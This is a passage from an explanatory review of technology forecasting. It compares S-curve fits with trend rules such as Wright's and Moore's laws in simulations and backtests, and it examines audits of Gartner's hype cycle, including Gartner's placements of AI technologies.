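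A forecaster can therefore be right about how fast a technology is growing now and badly wrong about when the growth will stop. Estimating the growth rate accurately still depends on a long record with fairly little noise. With 20 observations instead of 50, Wagenvoort's growth rate estimates also drifted, from too high at early cutoffs to too low at later ones.

The trade-off between ceiling and inflection point explains why fitted ceilings scatter, but not why most of them are too low. Wagenvoort attributes the low bias to the geometry of the curve and the missing later data, based on the simulations, though not every simulation produced it. When the noise was proportional to the technology's level, a noise setting of 0.1 produced almost no bias, and Wagenvoort had to raise it to 0.25 to get a comparable underestimate. With noise five times the usual level and only 20 observations, the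 median ceiling was too high. Fitted ceilings are usually too low under moderate noise, but a forecaster with very erratic data can't assume they will be.

### Earlier findings from product sales

Marketing researchers had found a similar bias three decades earlier. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the Bass model, in which adoption depends on outside influence (p) and imitation (q). Forecasters who fitted the model often got a ceiling close to the number of people who had already adopted. Across twelve innovations, for each 10 percent increase in the observed number of adopters, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 percent and q fell by about 10 percent.

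Real markets could produce this pattern if the population grew or the price fell. To rule out such causes, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data from the Bass model and found shifts of about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and the estimated q 30 percent too high. The bias was larger when the data were noisier, when there were fewer data points, and when more of the adoption was still to come. In six innovations they checked, adding parameters to the model made the shifts larger.

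Their upward bias in q seems to conflict with Wagenvoort's nearly exact growth rates, but the models and the amount of data differ. Sales forecasters rarely have 50 yearly observations, and Wagenvoort's growth estimates also became less accurate with fewer. The direction of the drift is less certain, because in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* the estimates moved in opposite directions depending on how skewed the true diffusion curve was. The error may therefore reverse when a forecaster fits a curve of the wrong shape.

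Practitioners also knew of the problem. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drew on 15,000 to 20,000 fits made over 22 years and warned that every fitting program tends to estimate a low ceiling. Modis's remedy was to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest plausible ceiling. Even so, after ten years, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low.

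Modis also gave a rule of thumb from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), which used some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover about half of the fitted curve and each point is accurate to 10 percent, the ceiling is accurate to within 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. But if the fitted ceiling is too low, the data will seem to cover more of the curve than they do, and the rule will overstate the ceiling's accuracy.

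### Amara's law

Roy Amara, an analyst at the Institute for the Future, is known for remarking that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes this to excited people forgetting the mundane reasons why a technology has little immediate impact and overlooking how its consequences compound.

Wagenvoort proposes an additional, statistical cause. A curve fitted early slightly overestimates adoption in the near term, because the estimated growth rate is a little too high, and greatly underestimates it later, because the estimated ceiling is too low. This fits the long-run underestimation in Amara's law much better than the short-run overestimation. In the main simulations, the estimated growth rate was less than 1 percent too high, which is far too little to account for the inflated short-run hopes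 Amara had in mind. Most people also form their expectations without fitting a curve. The statistical explanation is most useful for formal forecasts, such as energy agencies' repeated underestimates of solar power, to which curve fitting may have contributed.

### A correction and its limits

If the bias is predictable, a forecaster can try to correct it. Wagenvoort's method, a parametric bootstrap, simulates new data from the fitted model to estimate the error in the fitting procedure.

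The correction starts with an ordinary fit, which gives a growth rate and noise level that are roughly right and a ceiling that is probably too low. The forecaster then simulates many series with that growth rate and noise, using an arbitrary ceiling, and cuts them off at different points. Refitting each one shows how far the fitted ceiling typically falls short of the true one at each cutoff. The forecaster uses the cutoff at which the simulated fits put the inflection point as many years ahead as the real fit does. If fitted ceilings at that cutoff average 0.4 of the true one, a real fitted ceiling of 4,000 is corrected to 4,000 / 0.4 = 10,000. Finally, the forecaster re-estimates the growth rate and inflection point with the new ceiling.

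In simulations cut off at 5 percent, the correction raised the median estimate of the ceiling from 0.4 times the true value to about 1. The middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value, so an individual forecast could still be far off.

The correction weakens when the data are noisy. At twice the baseline noise and with 1 to 5 percent of the curve visible, the median corrected ceiling was only 0.3 to 0.8 of the true one. The method worked at that noise level when Wagenvoort supplied the true growth rate and noise level, so the failure comes from having to estimate them. Short records cause the same problem. The method also requires errors that scale with the technology. If the errors have a fixed absolute size, the bias depends on the true ceiling, which is what the forecaster is trying to find.

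Wagenvoort applied the correction to two real datasets that fall outside the conditions in which it worked well in the simulations. The solar power data had 50 yearly observations and about five times the baseline noise, and the electric car data had 15 observations and about four times the baseline noise. The corrected fits predict that solar capacity will grow from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030, and that electric cars will grow from about 20 percent of new car sales to about 70 percent in 2030. Wagenvoort presents these forecasts as illustrations of the method, and they cannot yet be checked.

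### Whether there is an S-curve at all

The researchers generated every series in these experiments from an S-curve, so the results measure how wrong a forecaster will be if the technology follows an S-curve, but can't show whether a given technology does. Wagenvoort's search stopped at a ceiling of 1,000,000, so it would have assigned a finite ceiling even to a series growing exponentially without limit.

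Modis accepted two grounds for using an S-curve. Either something multiplies while competing for a limited resource, or the data fit a large section of the curve well, which is impossible early on. The forecaster must also decide what to measure. Modis fitted curves to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and its cumulative revenue and got "dramatically different" forecasts. The choice between them depended on whether Microsoft was a passing phenomenon or a permanent one, which simulations cannot determine.

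Modis nevertheless regarded well-established logistic growth as the action of a natural law. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, rejects that view and treats S-curves as observed regularities that the next technology may not follow. The strongest evidence of regularity comes from *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), which found that 120 mature technologies had diffusion curves of much the same shape. But the study included only technologies that had reached at least 80 percent of their ceiling, so its sample has the same survivorship bias as the historical case studies.

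A new method can also start a new S-curve in performance where the old one levels off, so a forecaster might estimate the first method's ceiling correctly and still be wrong about the field. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to measures of AI ability and explicitly assumes that progress will level off unless there are significant breakthroughs.

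## Backtests: S-curve forecasts scored on past technologies

Unlike simulations, backtests measure how well S-curves forecast real technologies. Researchers make a forecast from the data up to some past date and score it against what happened next. They have tested forecasts of technologies' cost, performance and adoption, and of the number of papers about them. In two of these tests, S-curves did no better than simpler rules or did worse. In the test where S-curves did best, the researchers didn't compare them with a simpler rule.

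### Trend rules without a ceiling

The main rivals to the S-curve are rules that assume improvement will continue at its past pace. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed, for aircraft, that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

$$y = B x^{-w}$$

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is the number of units made so far, B is a constant and w sets the speed of learning. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the density of computer chips. In its general form, it says that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

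$$y = B e^{-mt}$$

Here t is time and m is the rate of decline. Neither rule includes a level at which improvement stops.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four related rules on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. For successive years in each record, they fitted every rule to the earlier data and forecast later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. They left a rule that combined the two out of the ranking because it fitted past data well but forecast badly.

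The test gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the actual production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so anyone using it to forecast a date must also forecast production. Moore's law doesn't require this because it predicts cost from time alone.

The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially, as Nagy and colleagues found for almost every technology. If cumulative production grows by 25 percent a year, it doubles about every three years, so a 20 percent cost reduction per doubling amounts to about 7 percent a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

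Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of forecasting distance. Converted back from the log scale, their figures give a typical error of a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules, so a forecaster gains much less from choosing the best rule than from working on a predictable technology.

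The study shows that forecasters could do tolerably well for a decade without assuming a ceiling. It can't show that a ceiling would have made the forecasts worse, because none of the six rules was an S-curve.

### How errors grow with forecasting distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much a trend forecast should miss by. They treated Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect persists. In the simplest case, where the shocks are independent, a forecast made h years ahead from n past yearly changes has an error variance of

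$$\sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{n}\right)$$

where σ is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from the new shocks that build up over h years. The second comes from misjudging the drift, because an error in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the distance. With ten past changes, the typical error is 2.7 times one year's shock at five years and 7.7 times at twenty. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the misjudged drift matters more than the new shocks.

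Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that are correlated from year to year. They backtested the model on 53 technologies and found that, once rescaled by the formula, the errors followed roughly the same distribution across technologies and forecast horizons. A forecaster can therefore attach a range to a trend forecast and know how often such ranges have held. That range doesn't account for a ceiling, except to the extent that past technologies hit one during the test.

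### Performance that moves in steps

Cost per unit tends to fall fairly smoothly, but other measures of performance often improve unevenly. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance generally didn't follow a single S-curve. It stayed flat for long periods and then jumped.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built a forecasting model on this idea in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. The model, Step And Wait, estimates how large a technology's next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive, using the records of that technology and the others in the sample. They tested it on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. For each technology, they tracked one measure, such as lumens per watt or dots per square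 inch, and held back the last five years of data. They also ran each model with extra variables, such as the technology's year of introduction and the number of competing technologies.

| Forecasting rule | Median error | Median error with extra variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change from the last observation | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
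| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential trend | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.24 means a miss of roughly 27 percent. A forecast of no change in performance had smaller errors than every smooth curve, with or without the extra variables. The logistic curve was clearly more accurate than the exponential trend without the extra variables, but the two were equally accurate with them.

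The test's design somewhat favored forecasts of no change. Sood and colleagues recorded the best product on sale, which changes only when a company launches something better, and a five-year window may contain no launch. Most of the holdout periods also covered the same calendar years, 2005 to 2009, so the 25 results are not fully independent. If a technology is improving, a forecast of no change will eventually fail.

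Some errors were also much larger than the medians. For LED lighting, every model that used the extra variables had an average error of 1.13 to 1.47 on the logarithmic scale, a factor of more than three. Step And Wait missed LEDs by as much as the smooth curves did, so it can describe jumps better than predict an unusually large one.

### Optical lithography and its predicted limits

A forecaster who can't estimate a ceiling from data may try to calculate one from physics. Chipmakers did this for optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns by shining light through a mask and a lens. The smallest feature it can print is approximately

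$$d = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the lens's numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light it gathers) and k₁ depends on the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive coating. With blue light of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.28 and a k₁ of 0.8, the limit is about 1.2 micrometres. With ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, an aperture of 1.35 and a k₁ of 0.28, it is about 0.04 micrometres, or 30 times smaller. Engineers moved from something like the first set of values to the second over a few decades.

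*Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1995) describes how experts repeatedly predicted that optical lithography was close to its natural limit, and how it repeatedly passed the limits they had set. Henderson traced the errors to unforeseen developments outside the core technology, including better components such as lenses and changes in what chipmakers needed. The experts used a sound formula for the limit, but they put in values that other people were still improving.

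Lithography shows how a predicted performance ceiling can be wrong even when the physics is right. Henderson chose the case because the technology had lasted unexpectedly long, so it can't show how often predicted limits fail.

### False growth spurts in research fields

Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, tested S-curves on the number of papers posted each month in 148 subfields of the preprint server arXiv. They fitted one curve to the first third of each series, to represent an emerging technology, and another to the first two-thirds, to represent an established one. They used each curve to forecast the next three years. Their baseline was ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from the previous value and the previous error.

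Across all 148 subfields, the S-curve had a median error of 36 percent, against 38 percent for the baseline. Its mean error was 985 percent, against 50 percent for the baseline. The S-curve was therefore about as accurate as the baseline on a typical series, but wildly wrong on a few.

Glavackij and colleagues also trained a neural network on most of the subfields and compared all three methods on the rest. The results for the S-curve and the baseline on this smaller group, as percentage errors, were:

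| | S-curve, median | S-curve, mean | Baseline, median | Baseline, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the series | 42.9 | 5,876 | 51.5 | 60.2 |
| First two-thirds of the series | 22.9 | 35.2 | 26.7 | 49.7 |

The S-curve had the lowest percentage error on later-stage series of the three methods, including the neural network, but its mean error on early series was about a hundred times the baseline's. Glavackij and colleagues concluded that forecasters should generally prefer the simple baseline, although their figures support the S-curve for fields that have gone through much of their growth.

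The huge errors were overestimates. When a field had not yet taken off, the fitting program placed the start of a growth spurt at the end of the data, where it barely worsened the fit. The forecast rose steeply while the real series stayed flat. An S-curve has to rise somewhere, so fitting one to a flat series forces the forecaster to predict a takeoff that may never happen. The simulations in the previous section usually produced ceilings that were too low, but their data contained real growth.

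Paper counts measure researchers' activity, which can rise while a technology stalls, and a subfield can contain many technologies. The baseline also wasn't a pure trend rule. The result is mainly evidence about the risk of fitting S-curves before a series has taken off, which comes from the curve's shape, whatever the series measures.

### Adoption histories of 120 technologies

The best evidence for S-curves comes from chapter 4 of Wagenvoort's thesis, which covers the adoption of 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Wagenvoort and three coauthors used a curve with one more parameter than the logistic:

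$$\frac{dP}{dt} = bP\left(1 - \left(\frac{P}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

P is the level of adoption, K is the ceiling and b is the initial growth rate. The extra parameter β sets how early growth begins to slow. When β = 1, the curve is logistic. They found that β = 2/3 suited most technologies, which puts the inflection point at about 46 percent of the ceiling and makes the curve slightly asymmetric.

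Each forecast used Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, meaning a judgment made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. The prior for the ceiling was broad, but its most likely value was 36 times the current level of adoption, which added information about the ceiling that early data lack. Median forecasts made when adoption was at 5 percent of its ceiling were about 7 percent too low, pooled over all forecast distances, so the method largely avoided the low bias of ordinary early fits.

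The main test cut each series off at 5 percent of its eventual ceiling, which left 68 technologies with enough early data. It then checked the forecast when the technology reached each later level. The table gives the median error as a factor, so 2 means the forecast was twice or half the true value.

| Level the technology had reached | Asymmetric curve (β = 2/3) | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
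| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

These errors are larger than Wagenvoort's description of them as typically within a factor of two. The thesis reports them as natural logarithms, and an error of 1.0 on that scale is a factor of 2.7. Being off by a factor of 2.4 is still impressive for a forecast of the final level made with 95 percent of the technology's growth still to come. The error averaged over all later levels fell from a factor of about 2.5 for forecasts made at 5 percent of the ceiling to 1.8 at 25 percent and 1.4 at 50 percent.

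The Gompertz curve had lower average errors than the asymmetric curve for forecasts made at the 10, 25 and 50 percent marks. Wagenvoort still rejected it because its forecasts were too low, by almost half when made at the 5 percent mark, and its ranges were much too narrow. Earlier in the project, coauthor J. Doyne Farmer had presented the Gompertz curve as the common shape of 47 technologies in a talk at the Santa Fe Institute. The thesis suggests that pooling technologies with different growth rates can make the average look like a Gompertz curve even when the individual histories don't.

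#### Ranges and dates

The forecast ranges were too narrow at first, mainly at the top, because technologies grew more than the model allowed. Wagenvoort widened them by an amount estimated from the same backtests. The share of outcomes that fell within the ranges was then much closer to the stated probabilities, though not a perfect match. As a check, Wagenvoort refitted the adjustment with each technology left out in turn, and the ranges performed almost as well on the technology left out.

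Dates were harder. In a separate test, Wagenvoort supplied the true ceiling and asked when each technology would reach a given fraction of it. The median errors, in years, were all on the late side:

| Data available up to | Technologies | 25% of ceiling | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of ceiling | 56 | 4.7 late | 7.9 late | 12.0 late | 12.1 late |
| 10% of ceiling | 86 | 1.1 late | 1.6 late | 3.3 late | 6.0 late |

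So even a forecaster who knew where a technology would level off would typically have predicted that it would get there later than it did. With data up to 10 percent of the ceiling, the 90 percent interval for the date of the halfway point contained the actual date for only 45 percent of technologies, or 76 percent after widening.

Poor growth-rate estimates also caused some of the error in the main forecasts. Early data gave nearly exact growth rates in the simulations. But in forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling, the estimated rate was typically only about three-quarters of the rate implied by its full history. When Wagenvoort ran the same procedure on artificial data from the model, the ratio was 0.94. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from differences between real technologies and the model, possibly in how noisy early growth is.

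#### How the sample was chosen

Wagenvoort started with 1,362 series and discarded more than nine-tenths of them.

| Reason for removal | Series removed | Series left | Distinct technologies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | | 1,362 | 339 |
| Fewer than ten data points | 404 | 958 | 290 |
| Not yet at 80% of the estimated ceiling | 290 | 668 | 216 |
| Fewer than five points below 35% of the ceiling | 211 | 457 | 155 |
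| Duplicates of the same technology | 302 | 155 | 155 |
| Unclear ceiling, erratic data or not a technology | 34 | 121 | 121 |
| Close correlation with another series | 1 | 120 | 120 |

Most of these steps are reasonable, and only mature technologies have a known outcome to test against. But the 80 percent rule removed 74 technologies that had not clearly levelled off, and Wagenvoort removed others, such as lithium-ion batteries and high-speed rail, because their growth showed no visible bend towards a ceiling. The sample therefore consists of technologies that turned out to follow an S-curve, which a forecaster can't know at the 5 percent mark. Wagenvoort repeated the test with 34 of the technologies removed in the last two steps and got similar results, but that version still left out the 74 that the 80 percent rule had removed.

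The test also used some information from the future, because Wagenvoort took β = 2/3 from the complete histories of the same 120 technologies and checked the prior against them. The resulting overfitting is probably small, as Wagenvoort argues, because there are so few shared parameters. A more serious gap is that the other models in the comparison were also S-curves (the logistic, Gompertz and Bass), so the test shows which S-curve forecasts best but not how any of them compares with a trend continued without a ceiling.

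#### Nuclear power, gas and hydropower

Wagenvoort also tested the model on some deliberately hard cases. From data up to 1974, the model predicted that nuclear power would supply about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, over four times the actual figure of about 2,500. Growth slowed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and a forecast from 1984, when the slowdown was already in the data, was reasonably accurate. No curve fitted to adoption data could have predicted the accidents, although the widened 95 percent range from 1974 included the actual outcome, near its lower edge.

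The forecasts for gas and hydropower had the opposite error. Both had levelled off as shares of the world's energy use, but total energy use kept growing, so their output rose above the range that a fixed ceiling allowed. A ceiling that grew by 2 percent a year gave good forecasts, but Wagenvoort chose that rate from a century of data on energy demand and tested it on technologies expected to fit it.

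### Solar power

Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* underestimated the growth of solar power. Their scenarios showed yearly installations soon levelling off, but actual installations kept climbing. On an S-curve of total capacity, yearly installations level off near the inflection point, so each edition in effect placed that point close to the present, and the agency kept moving it later. The agency presents these as scenarios that follow from stated policies, not as forecasts, but readers often treated them as forecasts.

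Wagenvoort's comparison with the scenarios collected for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's sixth assessment suggests a similar problem. In the typical scenario, solar grows about 5.5 percent a year, from 1.9 petawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024 to 7.7 in 2050. Its recent growth rate is about 30 percent. Wagenvoort's median forecast for 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours, which implies average growth of roughly 15 percent a year and is about as much useful energy as the whole world uses today.

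S-curves can also underestimate solar. Wagenvoort's model used data up to 2010, when solar supplied 0.04 percent of the world's useful energy, to forecast the next 14 years. By 2024 the share had reached 2.4 percent. The actual amount of solar energy that year was above the median forecast and only just inside the 95 percent range, which Wagenvoort attributes to how early in solar's growth the forecast began. The model overestimated wind capacity, and the real figures from 2017 to 2019 fell below its range.

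The thesis gives a 90 percent range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours for solar in 2050. A later version by Wagenvoort and colleagues gives 18 to 290, with a median of about 85. The top of the range fell by more than a third between versions, which shows how much it depends on modeling choices when a technology is at perhaps 2 percent of its ceiling. The model also leaves out energy demand, and 290 petawatt-hours is more than three times what the world now uses.

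Nagy and colleagues applied one of the trend rules, Moore's law, to cost data for 1977 to 2009. They predicted that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11). According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average for new utility-scale plants was close to 6 cents in 2020, but electricity from home systems generally cost more. The forecast was right that costs would fall, but scoring it properly would require 2020 costs for home systems.

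### When an S-curve beats the trend

The missing comparison in Wagenvoort's test can be estimated roughly. Suppose adoption follows a logistic curve, and a forecaster at share s₀ of the ceiling extends the curve's initial growth rate b with no ceiling. When the real technology reaches share s, the trend forecast will be too high by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - s_0}{1 - s}$$

A trend forecast made when a technology is at 5 percent of its ceiling would be off by a factor of 1.06 when the technology reaches 10 percent, 1.3 at 25 percent, 1.9 at 50 percent, 3.2 at 70 percent and 19 at 95 percent. The asymmetric S-curve's measured errors were 1.5 at 10 percent, 2.5 at 25 percent, 2.8 at 50 percent and 2.7 at 70 percent. The trend forecast would have been more accurate until the technology was somewhere past half its ceiling, and the S-curve after that.

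This calculation favors the trend forecast because it assumes a perfectly known growth rate and no noise, while the S-curve errors come from real data, so a real trend forecast would lose its lead earlier. Still, at a growth rate of 0.3 a year, a technology needs about ten years to go from 5 to 50 percent of its ceiling. Over that decade, a forecaster has little to gain from adding a ceiling and could easily add one that is too low. For example, solar's growth up to 2024 was still almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which is why an S-curve fitted in 2010 forecast too little growth.

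S-curves do better than trend forecasts when a technology is visibly slowing, when the quantity has a natural upper bound, such as a share of households, and when the forecast reaches decades ahead. In Glavackij and colleagues' later-stage series, S-curves did better even three years ahead. A trend forecast of adoption with no upper limit eventually predicts more users than there are people.

The case for S-curves is much weaker for forecasting performance. In Sood and colleagues' test, the logistic curve beat an exponential trend in only one of two versions and lost to a forecast of no change in both. Even a ceiling derived from physics can move, as lithography shows. Before a technology takes off, there is little data for fitting either a trend or an S-curve, and the S-curve may also predict a growth spurt that never comes. At that stage, a forecaster would do better to use a trend with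 an uncertainty range widened according to Farmer and Lafond's formula, and to add a ceiling only when the data begin to show growth slowing.

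## Audits of the hype cycle

An S-curve forecast is a number, so researchers can compare it with the outcome. The hype cycle has no equation, and its vertical axis has no units. Auditors have therefore mostly checked whether technologies pass through the five phases in order, and how many reach the plateau. They have found that most technologies don't follow the pattern, though many of them took their data from Gartner's own charts.

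### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner publishes more than 100 hype cycles, each for a field or an industry. The best known covers emerging technologies, and its 2024 edition showed 25 of them (Gartner, 2024). Gartner chooses these from a much larger pool, which had over 1,800 profiles according to Gartner (2017) and over 2,000 by 2023 according to VC Cafe's *Now it's official* (2023).

One analyst is usually responsible for each dot on a hype cycle chart and has to persuade colleagues that it is in the right place. In interviews with academic researchers, Gartner analysts said they drew on vendor briefings, conversations with clients, market forecasts, press coverage and sometimes Google search trends. Dozens of analysts, and sometimes hundreds, may argue over a single chart. The analysts called the final position a judgment, and one said that less experienced colleagues tend to move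 dots forward every year even without evidence of wider adoption.

Each technology also gets an estimated time to the plateau: under two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Linden and Fenn listed signs to guide this estimate. A fast technology is easy to use, runs on existing infrastructure, has several strong vendors and moves quickly from consumers to companies. A slow one depends on advances in basic science or on scarce skills, forces firms to reorganise, or inspires a science-fiction-style fascination far ahead of what it can do. They gave no formula for weighing these signs and published no record of past durations from which a reader could derive one.

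### Which of Gartner's statements can fail

Outsiders can hardly prove a dot's position wrong, because Gartner doesn't publish a measurement behind it. Even Armour, a consultant who defends the curve in *More than the Hype*, calls the placement method "a closely guarded secret". But Gartner sometimes revises a position in a way that implies the earlier one was wrong. One analyst described a rule against moving a dot backwards, but in 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services, which customers rent over the internet, from the slope back to the trough, as THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported.

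The time bands are easier to check. The plateau begins when about 30 percent of the target audience has adopted the technology, so a band of two to five years amounts to a forecast that adoption will reach that level in two to five years. A checker still has to decide who the target audience is. The longest band, "more than ten years", can be proved wrong only if the technology reaches the plateau sooner, so it still holds if the technology never gets there.

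Gartner's general claim is that passage through the hype cycle "often takes between three and five years", with some technologies dropping out along the way. Gartner doesn't quantify "often", so a long list of slower technologies wouldn't contradict the claim. Linden and Fenn's three speeds are similarly hard to contradict because together they cover nearly every duration from two years to twenty. A forecast based on them can be wrong only if it assigns a technology to one speed in advance.

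Some of the text that accompanies the charts is more specific. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) predicted that composite AI, which combines several AI techniques in one system, would be the standard within two years. That deadline passed in mid-2026, but scoring the prediction requires agreeing on what share of new AI systems must use composite AI for it to count as "the standard".

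### Following technologies from chart to chart

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after finding no retrospective of Gartner's charts. It traces more than 200 technologies through the annual emerging technologies charts from 1995 onwards. Mullany found only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, that Gartner had identified early and that had then moved along the curve roughly as the model predicts. More than 50 appeared on the chart for just one year. Icon Ventures concluded that Gartner's predictions had not held up that well.

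The technologies on the 1995 chart alone had very different outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that it now attracts little notice. Emergent computing disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition seemed close to maturity but took decades longer to get there.

Mullany also found that Gartner had missed most important technologies until they were well into their adoption. The usual example is the smartphone. David Gerard, a critic of the technology industry, points out that it first appeared on the chart in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment, and never had a peak. Gartner now uses this case to train new analysts. Linden and Fenn's model allows for fast technologies that skip the peak and the trough, so the smartphone doesn't refute it. But a company relying on the chart would have had no warning of one of the most important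 products of the period.

The Economist extended the exercise in August 2024, in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without these swings, and some boomed, collapsed and stayed down. It estimated that six in ten technologies that entered the trough did not recover.

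If four in ten technologies that enter the trough recover, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies enter the trough. Roughly three in ten enter it and never recover. This assumes that every technology that recovered went on to wide adoption, and both original figures are rough. Even so, a buyer who assumes that a technology in the trough will recover would be wrong more often than right.

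Audits of this kind probably undercount successes. Gartner's emerging technologies chart has limited space, and Gartner's analysts have described a rule that removes a technology after at most three years. If a technology takes three to five years to pass through the full cycle, most successful technologies would leave that chart before they finished, though they may continue on a more specialised chart. A technology that disappears may also have become an ordinary part of other products, so its absence from next year's chart is weak evidence that it failed.

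The share that "do not rise again" also depends on when the audit ends. In 2003 Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost" technology, one that basically works but has too little user interest or business justification to spread. An auditor in 2005 would have counted it as a failure, but within about a decade streaming video was a mass-market product. Slow recoveries like this would lower the Economist's figure of six in ten but also make Gartner's claim of three to five years less accurate.

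### Academic tests

Researchers have also questioned what the curve measures. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023), a literature review, repeats Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer's 2010 objection that it is unclear whether the vertical axis shows visibility or expectations. The two can move in opposite directions, since a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers what people expect of it. Expectations also differ between groups. Engineers who read technical journals may be losing interest in a technology just as newspaper readers first hear of it, so a single curve may describe neither group.

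Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and found that the records did not fit the model consistently. They suggested dropping the fixed sequence but still looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within established models of a technology's life cycle. The result is damaging for Gartner because the data were its own, and its analysts place technologies with the curve in mind.

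Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), in *Picking the ICT technology winners*, analysed 151 technologies from Gartner's hype cycles of 2008 to 2017 and appear to reach the opposite conclusion. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites their study as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages before winning wide acceptance. But the study's data are positions chosen by Gartner's analysts, and analysts who expect technologies to follow the curve will tend to move them along it. Testing the model requires a measure that Gartner doesn't control.

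According to Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs coded several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2008 and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three of the fuel technologies they followed. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) compared a model of hype with publication data on organic light-emitting diodes and found what it described as a qualitative match. It also noted that, despite the hype-cycle curve's popularity with companies, researchers had had little success in verifying it by experiment. These studies support the idea that attention can surge and collapse, but they can't show how common the pattern is, because each covers a single field and researchers tend to choose fields already known for their hype.

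Simulations have shown that the pattern could arise without a technology following any schedule of its own. *Modeling Hype* links technical progress, expectations, media attention and adoption in feedback loops, and in preliminary runs its model produces an overshoot in expectations like the one in Gartner's curve. In *Mirage of maturity*, Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) argue that social dynamics alone can generate the whole curve, including the recovery. If they are right, expectations may rise after a trough even if the technology has not matured, and an analyst who took the rise as evidence of maturity could move an unchanged technology towards the plateau on Gartner's chart.

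### Gartner's placements of AI

Gartner's emerging technologies charts put several kinds of AI at or near the peak over the past decade. Adding the time band to the year of the chart gives a date by which each should have reached the plateau:

| Technology | Year of chart | Time to plateau | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 2015 | 5 to 10 years | 2020–2025 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2017 | More than 10 years | After 2027 |
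| Machine learning | 2017 | 2 to 5 years | 2019–2022 |
| Deep learning | 2017 | 2 to 5 years | 2019–2022 |
| Generative AI | 2023 | 2 to 5 years | 2025–2028 |

The 2015 forecast for autonomous vehicles was too optimistic. Its window has closed, and although driverless taxis carry paying passengers in a few cities, they are far from 30 percent of any broad market. By 2017 Gartner had changed the forecast to "more than ten years", which has held so far. Gartner wrote in its 2024 report on AI that usage had grown in some locations despite severe skepticism, new restrictions and the withdrawal of some operating licenses. The revised forecast fits that pace, but it would also have been correct if the cars had never worked.

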